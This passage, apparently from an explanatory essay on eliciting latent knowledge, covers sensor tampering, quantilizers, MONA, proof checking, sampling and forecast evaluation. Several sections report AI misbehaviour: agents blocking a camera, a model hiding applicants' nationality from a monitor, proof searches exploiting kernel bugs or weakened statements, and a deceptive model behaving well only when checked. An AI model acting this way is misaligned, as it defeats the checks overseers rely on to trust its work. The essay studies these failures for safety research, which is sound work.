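Christiano and colleagues suggest having cameras watch one another, which would make it harder to tamper with all of them at once. In the best case, extra sensors help a great deal. If 1 plan in 10,000 fools the first camera and, independently, 1 in 10,000 fools the second, only 1 in 100 million fools both. A search over 10,000 plans then has about a 0.01% chance of finding a plan that fools both, compared with 63% for a single camera. But searching over 100 million plans brings the chance back to 63%.

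Real sensors also tend to fail together. A replica diamond on the pedestal looks real on every camera in the room, so a tenth camera adds little protection against it. Scales under the pedestal would help until some plan used a replica of the right weight. Each sensor that counts towards the score adds a reading that the winning plan has to get right, either by keeping the real diamond in place or by faking the reading. The same is true of a trained tampering detector if its output feeds into the score.

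Even if extra sensors turn out to be enough for one system, Christiano and colleagues call that success "at best an empirical contingency".

### Limited selection

Another approach is to limit how hard the system searches for high-scoring actions, without changing the sensors. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, for a system called a quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks actions by their score, then picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution instead of taking the best action. The distribution might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it.

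Suppose a program samples a million plans from the trusted distribution and about 100 of them tamper with the camera. An ordinary search takes the top plan, which is one that tampers. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 draws one plan at random from the best 10,000. Even if all 100 tampering plans are among those, the chance of drawing one of them is 1%, and sampling a billion plans instead wouldn't raise it.

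If the trusted distribution gives an action *a* the probability D(*a*), the quantilizer chooses *a* with probability at most D(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of sampling actions directly from the trusted distribution. With *q* = 0.01, it is at most 100 times as large.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out the assumptions behind the bound. True performance is the sum of a part that the score measures and a part that it leaves out. In the simplest version, the omitted part can only lower performance, and it does so by at most *k* on average for actions from the trusted distribution. The quantilizer's average loss from the omitted part is then at most *k*/*q*.

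The assumption about *k* is hard to check in the SmartVault. Nobody can measure the rate of undetectable tampering by watching footage, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 needs some other argument, such as that the plans imitate people who would hardly ever cover a camera. If the real rate is 1 in 100, the bound at *q* = 0.01 is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

The other assumption fails if ordinary actions bring large benefits that the score ignores. For example, a guard on patrol might also notice fires, but a quantilizer that selects only for the diamond's safety could favour plans without patrols.

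The bound also applies only to a single choice. A vault that makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of tampering, has about a 63% chance of tampering at least once. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

The limit that protects against bad plans also applies to good ones. If only 1 plan in a million in the trusted distribution protects the diamond, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts on average. A quantilizer is most useful where good plans are fairly common in that distribution and a modest improvement on human performance is enough.

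An easier alternative might be to search as usual but subtract a penalty for unusual actions. *when to use quantilization*, an essay on the same theory, explains that this loses the guarantee because the search still settles on one action, which could contain all the hidden harm. The essay also argues that for fully autonomous tasks, whose effects could be hugely good or bad, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guaranteed minimum.

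A robot planner can start from a sensible distribution of actions and still lack a quantilizer's protection. *PILOT* (2026) starts its cross-entropy method (CEM) search from the actions that a trained control model proposes. The search can then move away from those actions whenever the world model predicts a better result, so the final plan can be arbitrarily unlikely under the starting distribution.

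Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from the real aim. In one, a car earned its score for being far to the right, so an ordinary learner stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In all three tasks, quantilizers achieved the real aim better than learners that maximised the score. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in a task where a simulated body had to hop forwards, and only at *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the theory's assumptions. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of human demonstrations, so they only approximated the method the theorem describes.

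Hubinger and colleagues suggest getting a similar effect from a model that predicts text by training it to generate a reward before the output that earned it, and then asking for a moderately high reward rather than the highest possible one. They warn that a careless user could ask for a reward far above anything in the training data.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more general argument for limiting optimisation. It models an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective defined on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, random behaviour is safe, much as an untrained robot falls over. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still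 produces valuable results. Developers would have to find the right limit, and in the SmartVault they couldn't find it by increasing the search until the footage looked bad.

### Approving steps that people understand

Another option is to change what earns a good score. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding actions that make sense to an overseer instead of actions that lead to good results. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

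Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase its immediate reward plus all later rewards. An early action that disables a sensor therefore gets credit for the high scores that follow. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score from an overseer. The overseer bases this score on how useful they expect the action to be for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turned out.

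One of the experiments is a small version of the SmartVault. An agent on a grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when a box goes in. The agent is supposed to deliver one box, but it can push a box into the camera's line of sight and then deliver both. The second box adds 1 point, so blocking the camera raises the agent's score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

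Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon, which is the number of steps of future reward that training took into account. With accurate approval scores, the agent with a one-step horizon delivered a single box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for good performance but too short for tampering. The researchers could see which agents blocked the camera, but developers who can't detect tampering would have trouble telling where the safe range ends.

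The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In the first experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Code from the MONA-trained model scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

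In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while checking whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the text without triggering the monitor. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality had almost no effect on the model's decisions. Both methods received the same feedback, so the difference came from whether training passed later rewards back to the rewriting step.

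This protection disappears if approval depends on outcomes. In one variant, Farquhar and colleagues gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and based their approval of the text on the copy's decision. The agent again learned to encode nationality, this time in the text's tone.

That result rules out approving each SmartVault step just because the predictor forecasts good footage after it. The overseer has to approve steps for reasons they can follow. Farquhar and colleagues describe the danger of relying on forecasts, using the example of a prediction market. Traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the step without learning why it worked.

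MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could have written code that listed the expected answers. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for people to evaluate. A person who sees a step labelled "tape a photograph over the lens" can refuse it. The agent can still fool an overseer about an individual step, and it has an incentive to make its steps look good.

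The main drawback is the loss of good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. The SmartVault would lose much of its appeal, since its owner wanted it to run actuators that no human could operate. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first.

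### Short horizons

Limiting how far ahead a planner looks also reduces how much it can set up in advance. Many robot planners do this for other reasons. The planner in *ORD-WM* (2026) carries out only the first action of its best plan, then takes a new observation and plans again. Replanning corrects many wrong predictions before they build up, but it doesn't correct tampering, because the new observation comes through the same camera and will keep showing a safe diamond once a photograph covers the lens.

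Some theory also supports short horizons. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) above another that does better in the real world. The paper proves that such ranking reversals are essentially unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large enough range of policies. It also derives a safe horizon, within which no reversal can be larger than a small, accepted size. This result covers errors in the model's predictions, so it gives no protection when the model predicts everything correctly but the score depends on what the camera shows.

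Hubinger and colleagues consider it potentially safe, though still quite risky, to plan with forecasts a few days to a week ahead. They are mainly concerned that a longer-range forecast could describe a world that a hostile AI already influences. They argue that weaker predictors could forecast further ahead, because they will probably exist longer before any such AI does. If each choice depends only on the near future, a short horizon helps most when fooling the sensors would take a long series of preparations, and less when it would take a single action.

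### Trusting only bad news

People can also use forecasts as warnings, rather than to choose between actions. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a predictor what the world will look like after someone deploys a powerful new AI system. A forecast that everything will look fine is no reason to deploy it, since things would also look fine if the system had taken control of the cameras. But they think people can probably trust a forecast that the world will look ruined, because few plans would make a good world look that way. Such a forecast might persuade developers not to deploy the system.

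This method misses systems that would do harm while keeping the camera footage normal. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this gap but guess, with considerable uncertainty, that the method could still catch many of the dangerous cases. The method also assumes that publishing the forecast doesn't change what happens.

How much a veto helps depends on where the proposals come from. Suppose that out of 1,000 proposed systems, 900 are safe, 60 would cause a visible disaster, and 40 would cause a disaster that the cameras miss. A veto stops the 60, which lowers the share of dangerous systems from 10% to about 4%. Suppose instead that only 10 are safe, 950 would cause a visible disaster, and 40 would cause one that the cameras miss. The veto stops far more disasters, but 40 of the 50 systems that pass are dangerous.

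If developers respond to each veto by trying another design until one passes, they are therefore searching for a good-looking forecast, just as the SmartVault does. The veto stays one-sided only if they have a reason other than the absence of a veto to believe that a design is safe.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) develops a more cautious veto. Its guard checks each action against a set of plausible theories about the world and allows it only if the probability of harm is below a threshold under every theory. If the true theory had a high enough prior probability, the real risk of an allowed action is very unlikely to exceed that threshold.

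The paper also describes how the camera problem returns. Under one theory, the data show harm whenever it occurs, while under another they show harm whenever something records it. The two theories can otherwise make the same predictions about the data. If every past harm was recorded, the data give no reason to prefer the first theory, so the guard catches unrecorded harm only if the first theory is still in its set of theories.

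### Declining to build such planners

Developers could refuse to build systems that carry out plans no one understands whenever the predicted outcomes look good. Christiano and colleagues agree that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that such planning may turn out to be very effective for powerful AI systems, which would give people strong incentives to use it. Someone might then deploy it despite significant risk, whatever more careful developers did.

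Training a powerful predictor is expensive, but trying a new use for an existing one is cheap, so once several groups have good predictors, one group's caution does little to restrain the others. Hubinger and colleagues, who make this point, also think developers might be able to produce a very powerful AI system by ignoring the ELK problem and training a model to take actions whose predicted results a human is predicted to approve of.

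This is a good argument for working on ELK, but it doesn't make the SmartVault any safer to build. Someone who decides against building it can still use some planners that rely on predictions. If a robot arm pushes a block to the wrong place, its owner can see the mistake by looking at the table, and the arm has few ways to interfere with what the owner sees. Planning by predicted outcomes is much easier to defend in that case than in a system whose plans nobody can follow and whose results people know only through sensors that the plans can affect.

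## Checking outputs with proofs, tests and later outcomes

For many uses of a model, people can judge the output with a check that doesn't depend on the model. The owner of a robot arm, for example, can look at the table to see whether a plan worked. If the check is sound, people can use the output without knowing what the model represents or whether its reports are honest. Proofs allow the strictest check, but people can also test a sample of outputs or wait to see whether forecasts come true.

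### What a proof checker verifies

In a formal proof, every step follows from the axioms of mathematics by a basic rule of logic, and a computer program checks all the steps. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular such program among mathematicians.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, to prove "if A and B, then B and A", an author writes a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns them in reverse order. Lean's kernel, the small part of the program that everyone has to trust, computes the function's type by fixed rules and compares it with the statement. If the function returned the proofs in their original order, its type would be "if A and B, then A and B", and the kernel would reject it.

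The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. A language model may have found an accepted proof by insight or by trying millions of variations, and it may represent many facts that don't appear in its output, but the theorem still follows from the axioms. We can therefore trust the theorem without asking the model whether it is true, so we don't need a direct translator.

Readers have to check that a Lean proof adds no axioms and doesn't contain "sorry", the keyword that lets an author leave a step unproved. This check is easy to automate. *ProofGate*, an audit of 635 proofs by two AI systems, found no "sorry" and no axioms beyond an accepted list.

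### Bugs in the checker

A search for proofs that the kernel accepts can also find mistakes in the kernel, much as a search for good footage can find ways to fool a camera. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it.

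*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains what went wrong. The kernel failed to check one part of an unusual construction, and an unrelated bug in an old version of nanoda made it accept what Kumar's proof put in that part. The Lean developers released a fix an hour after someone reported the bug.

People disagree about how much a second checker helps. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker therefore gives good protection against accidental errors, but less against an author who searches for a flawed proof that both checkers accept.

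A stronger remedy is to prove that the checker is correct. Lean now ships with con-leche, a kernel that Anthropic's model Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, but not in the software that compiles and runs it. Lean therefore also includes a version written in Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug.

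The new kernel, con-leche, soon had a major test. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could check by reading (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it, according to the kernel's main human developer (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Breitner also writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being asked.

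Checking a proof can also mean running code that a model wrote. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to interpreting that claim, describes compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author first isolated the code from the rest of the computer, because unknown code could in theory delete files. The compilation eventually required a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

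### What the statement says

The kernel establishes that a formal statement follows from the axioms. It can't establish that the statement means what people think it means.

Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n*. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it also counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0. Someone trying to prove it would discover the mistake, because a false statement has no proof.

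A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is harder to notice. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately misstates Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version in effect requires two primes whose sum minus the target is zero, rather than two primes that add up to the target. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 gives 0. The pair (3, 3) therefore satisfies the altered statement for every even number from 6 upwards, although 3 + 3 equals only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis checked. All six kernels in the test accepted the proof of the altered statement.

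If a developer let a model write its own formal statements and rewarded it when the kernel accepted its proofs, training would favor statements that are too easy, because weakening a statement is one way to get a proof accepted.

Reading the statement protects against this, but statements can be long. Xena describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked all of these carefully, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof's existence is reasonable evidence against accidental mistakes that would make the statement false, but it does little to rule out a weakened statement, as the Goldbach example shows. Experts have already checked the definitions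 in Mathlib, Lean's main library, so a statement that uses only those is much easier to trust.

People can also misjudge what a proof covers because of the text around it. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. By Xena's count, 290 of them include Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who heard that the paper came with a Lean proof could easily assume that it covered the conjecture.

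Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI system can prove a correctly stated theorem by a different route from the written argument. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still contain errors. They say this mismatch exists in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up.

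Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve for every program. But their result is about all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent an expert from reading one short statement and confirming that it is right.

The most defensible arrangement is for people to write or check the formal statement themselves and rely on the model only for the proof. Lean (2026) recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may have been written dishonestly. Karazoupis's proof passed an online version of this tool, but the tool can't correct a formal statement that was wrong from the start.

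### How many useful outputs people can prove

Hubinger and colleagues considered using machine-checkable proofs to guard against a predictor outputting what it expects a hostile AI to write. They thought this was unlikely to work because people know how to formally verify almost none of the outputs they might want from a powerful AI, and because the verification would probably have weaknesses, especially if a human ever saw the output.

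Since then, formal proofs have become much faster to produce. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and some 500,000 lines. Anthropic's AI system produced its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

Machine-checked proofs now also include major new results, such as OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of equations that each specify the difference between two unknowns, modulo a large number. According to the conjecture, even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

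When OpenAI released the proof, almost nobody understood it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. But the proof had a Lean certificate, so mathematicians had strong evidence for the theorem before they could follow the argument. According to *Podcast about the Topic* (Aaronson, 2026), by the end of October Moshkovitz was giving talks on the proof, having studied it closely with others, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture.

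This kind of case makes ELK difficult because experts could not judge the model's output by reading it. The formal check let people confirm the theorem without relying on the model's honesty. The same release also gives some idea of the risk of skipping formal checks. Xena reports that a sign error led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

So Hubinger and colleagues' judgement now looks too pessimistic about mathematics. It still holds for most of what people ask models for, such as business advice, a diagnosis or a research plan, because nobody knows how to write "this plan will work and do no harm" as a formal statement. Their concern about human readers also still applies, because Moshkovitz and her colleagues had to study the AI's text to learn from it, and a formal check doesn't protect readers from misleading ideas in that text.

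Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, makes a broader objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people could not tell in advance whether an output powerful enough to end the danger from AI was safe to use, because its power would come from things the AI had worked out about the world that people had not.

One reply to Yudkowsky is that checking a solution can be far easier than finding it. For example, a computer can check the Unique Games proof, even though specialists had failed for years to find one. But this works only when people can state exactly what they want, and Yudkowsky is discussing plans that act on the whole world.

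Checkable outputs can still be worthwhile even if his claim about decisive ones is right. An AI-written kernel with a proof of consistency makes other proofs more trustworthy, and verified software could make computers harder to break into. But the existence of good proofs doesn't establish whether enough modest improvements of this kind would greatly reduce the danger from AI.

### Tests and samples

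Programmers usually test software instead of proving it correct. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, so a million different tests cover about 1 in 18 trillion of them. If a model wrote the function to misbehave on one particular input, the tests would almost certainly miss it.

A proof can cover every input, but only for the program as the proof describes it. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a developer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software toolkit into formal languages, mainly Lean. This led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, agree that the bugs were real but stress that a proof establishes only that a formal model of the code meets a formal specification.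 If the formal model leaves out the order in which two processes run, for example, the proof does not cover bugs that depend on that order.

People can usually check only a sample of a model's outputs. Suppose they pick 300 answers at random, check them thoroughly and find no failures. If the real failure rate is *r*, the chance of this result is (1 − *r*)^300, which is below 5% if *r* is more than about 1%. Statisticians therefore give 1% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* checks without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

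| Checks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A 1% failure rate may be fine for draft translations, which people can correct, but it would be far too high for a system that makes thousands of irreversible decisions. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million checks with no failures, which is impractical if each check needs an expert.

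The bound also assumes that the checks detect every failure. If they detect only one failure in five, 300 clean checks are compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. The SmartVault's checkers see only the footage, so they would never detect a well-made photograph over the lens, and no number of checks would give a useful bound.

The sample must also come from the same source as the cases that matter. If 1 plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera, a random sample of 300 plans has about a 97% chance of containing no tampering. Finding no tampering in that sample is little evidence about the plan that a large search would pick.

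### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are useful to check because their outcomes eventually become known. A forecast is usually a probability, so one outcome can't show whether it was good. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been reasonable. A long record of forecasts and their outcomes is more informative.

The Brier score is a common way to grade such a record. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

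Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten. The table compares three ways of forecasting those days.

| Forecast chance of rain | Calculation | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% every day | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² | 0.21 |
| 90% every day | 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² | 0.25 |
| 90% on the wet days, 10% on the dry days | 0.1² | 0.01 |

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The first forecaster in the table is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. The third is slightly underconfident, since it rained on all the days with a 90% forecast and none with a 10% forecast, but its forecasts are by far the most useful. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who knows only how often it rains on average can pass it.

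The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has probability *b* but reports *p*. The expected score is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when *p* = *b*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The property holds only if the report doesn't affect the outcome.

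A proper scoring rule doesn't solve ELK, because the score depends on the recorded outcome, which in the SmartVault is the footage. The record is evidence about the world only if the measurements behind it are accurate, and people have the most reason to trust measurements that the model can't influence.

### Records of AI forecasters

Even with good measurements, a score means little on its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow would be unimpressive. It recommends comparing forecasters on the same questions, including groups whose abilities people already roughly know.

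Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares AI systems with professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than 90% of the time. The gap was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026.

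These results don't prove that the teams are equal, since variation between questions could mask a small difference. Four professionals also ranked above every individual bot. The result for the best bots doesn't extend to AI forecasters in general, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute, the organisation behind the benchmark ForecastBench, compares AI models with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* considers the two groups likely to be level.

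Weather forecasting is among the best fields for building a track record, because forecasts are frequent and their outcomes are soon known. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths in the Atlantic and much of the Pacific better than any other publicly available model in the 2026 season up to 6 September. It also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead.

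People can rely on this record without knowing how the model represents a storm, because the storm's path shows whether each forecast was right, and neither the model nor its developers can affect that path. A former Hurricane Center branch chief from outside the company compiled the figures.

Average error doesn't measure everything users care about, though. The official forecasters avoid sudden changes, because a forecast that swings back and forth makes it hard to decide whether to evacuate. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the lowest average error, but its forecasts jumped around much more than the official ones. The former branch chief thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

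### Where a record stops applying

A model that makes one kind of forecast well may make a closely related kind badly. Local 10 reports that an AI model from the European weather centre predicted the paths of storms very well in 2025, but predicted the strength of the same storms over the same few days so badly that users would have done better with historical averages. Forecasters discovered the problem only because they measured strength separately.

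Long-range forecasts are harder to check, because a forecast for twenty years ahead takes twenty years to score. By then, the developer will probably be using a different model. A developer who collects 300 forecasts about the 2040s also gets fewer than 300 independent checks, because one unexpected war or invention could make a large share of them wrong together.

Short-range success is some evidence of general skill, since short- and long-range forecasts both depend on knowing how the world works. But a model can do well over three months largely by assuming that present trends will continue, or by repeating the probability from a betting market. These methods may help little in forecasting a world that has changed a great deal.

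Many hypothetical forecasts are never checked against an outcome. Suppose a company asks a model how two factory designs would perform and builds the one with the better forecast. The company can check that forecast, but it will never learn how the other factory would have performed. If the model consistently underestimates one type of design, the company will keep rejecting that type and never discover the mistake. It could test such forecasts by sometimes choosing a design at random, but only if a bad result would be acceptable.

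The uses that matter most for AI safety often combine these problems. A developer deciding whether to release a new system might ask a model what the world will look like ten years after the release. Such decisions are rare, and the outcome may be known too late to correct a mistake. Thousands of good forecasts about storms or quarterly sales would be only weak evidence that the model's answer was right.

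A deceptive model, which predicts well in training as a means to some other goal, could also build an excellent record. It would answer accurately whenever a mistake might come to light, and mislead people only when nobody could check. The usual defence against someone who behaves well only when watched is to check a random sample of their answers, chosen after they have given them. This works when every answer has a chance of being checked, but not for questions that nobody can check, which a capable model could probably recognise.

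### Consistency between forecasts

People can find some errors in a set of forecasts before any outcomes are known, by comparing them with each other. The probability that a city floods by 2040 can't be lower than the probability that it floods by 2035. The probability that two events both happen can't be higher than the probability of either one. If a set of forecasts breaks such a rule, at least one of the forecasts is wrong.

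The size of the inconsistency sets a minimum for the error. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that only one can win. The real probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so at least one forecast is too high by 10 percentage points or more. A gambler could also profit from someone who bets according to these forecasts. That person would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if its candidate wins, so the gambler could sell them a ticket on each candidate for $1.20 in total and never have to pay out more than a dollar.

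*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used such rules to look for errors in tasks where people don't know the right answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. A model can therefore be much better than people at a task and still make errors that people can detect.

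Consistency also seems to indicate accuracy. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency by how much a gambler could win from a set of forecasts, and compared it with Brier scores on questions whose answers were known. The more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. This makes consistency a useful early test for long-range forecasts, although the correlation comes from questions with known answers and might not hold for others.

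The correlation could also weaken if developers trained models to be consistent. A model that gives the two candidates 60% each can become consistent by lowering either forecast, even if lowering the other would be more accurate. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models already give fairly coherent answers, so these checks may catch fewer errors as models improve.

A model can also be consistent and still be wrong about the things people care about. A human simulator would pass these checks, as it would pass Smolin and Wilder's test. In the SmartVault, it could give a 99% chance that the diamond is safe today and a 98% chance that it will stay safe until tomorrow, even if the thief had already taken it.

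## Asking for predictions of human work

Nobody can formally prove that a research plan is good, and people often have to act on a plan before they can see how it turns out. For work like this, Hubinger and colleagues propose controlling whose output the predictor predicts. Their central advice is to ask for what capable people would write under favourable conditions, and never for what an AI system would write.

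The running example is research on AI safety. A user gives the predictor the opening of a paper from a strong group that has had several good years to work on a problem, and the predictor writes the rest. The result may contain mistakes, as human papers do, but such a group would have no reason to plant misleading ones. The user doesn't need access to the predictor's latent knowledge, because a predicted paper is something the predictor can output directly.

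A modest version would predict the work of one researcher who has always slept well and is always in a good mood. Hubinger and colleagues think a long run of one person's best days could already be very useful. A more ambitious version would predict the work of a large group over years.

A model trained to imitate particular people would have many of the same safety benefits, but there is no reason to expect it to do better than those people. A predictor could in principle output better work than anything in its training data if the prompt describes circumstances in which people would produce such work.

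### What a prompt does

A prompt is an observation conditional, so the predictor infers which hidden circumstances would best explain the prompt and continues it accordingly. It can also infer earlier events from later ones. In the paper's example, if someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

The author of a text is one of these hidden circumstances. Users can only supply observations that suggest a careful human expert, such as a name or an institution; they can't set the author directly. The predictor may attribute those observations to something else. For example, a web page offering the definitive textbook on AI alignment, with endorsements, could be real or an April Fools' joke. More observations help in this case, such as detailed reviews by specialists or the page still being up in May.

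Dates cause a similar problem. A page dated 2050 could be a real page from the future or fiction written today, and a model trained only on past text has never seen a page from the future. In informal tests in early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues found that a GPT-3.5 model often judged news articles to be fake once they carried a date after 2022, though it sometimes accepted the same article again when the date was 2100. That model is obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The suggested remedies, which apply to any predictor, are to train it on documents in date order, so that it always predicts later text from earlier text, or to label every training document with its true date and web address.

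### Why not ask for an AI's answer

Most people use language models through prompts that present the reply as written by an AI assistant. If the model works as a predictor, which is uncertain for today's assistants, it predicts what an AI system would write, based on what it has learned to expect of AI systems. Some AI systems in novels and safety papers are hostile, and some future ones may be. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider such prompts highly unsafe, but they expect prompts for text by humans, even fairly unusual ones, to be reasonably safe.

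Recent experiments support the premise that expectations about AI affect behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. For about two-thirds of the scenarios, they had generated documents about AIs in similar situations and added them to some models' training data.

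| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

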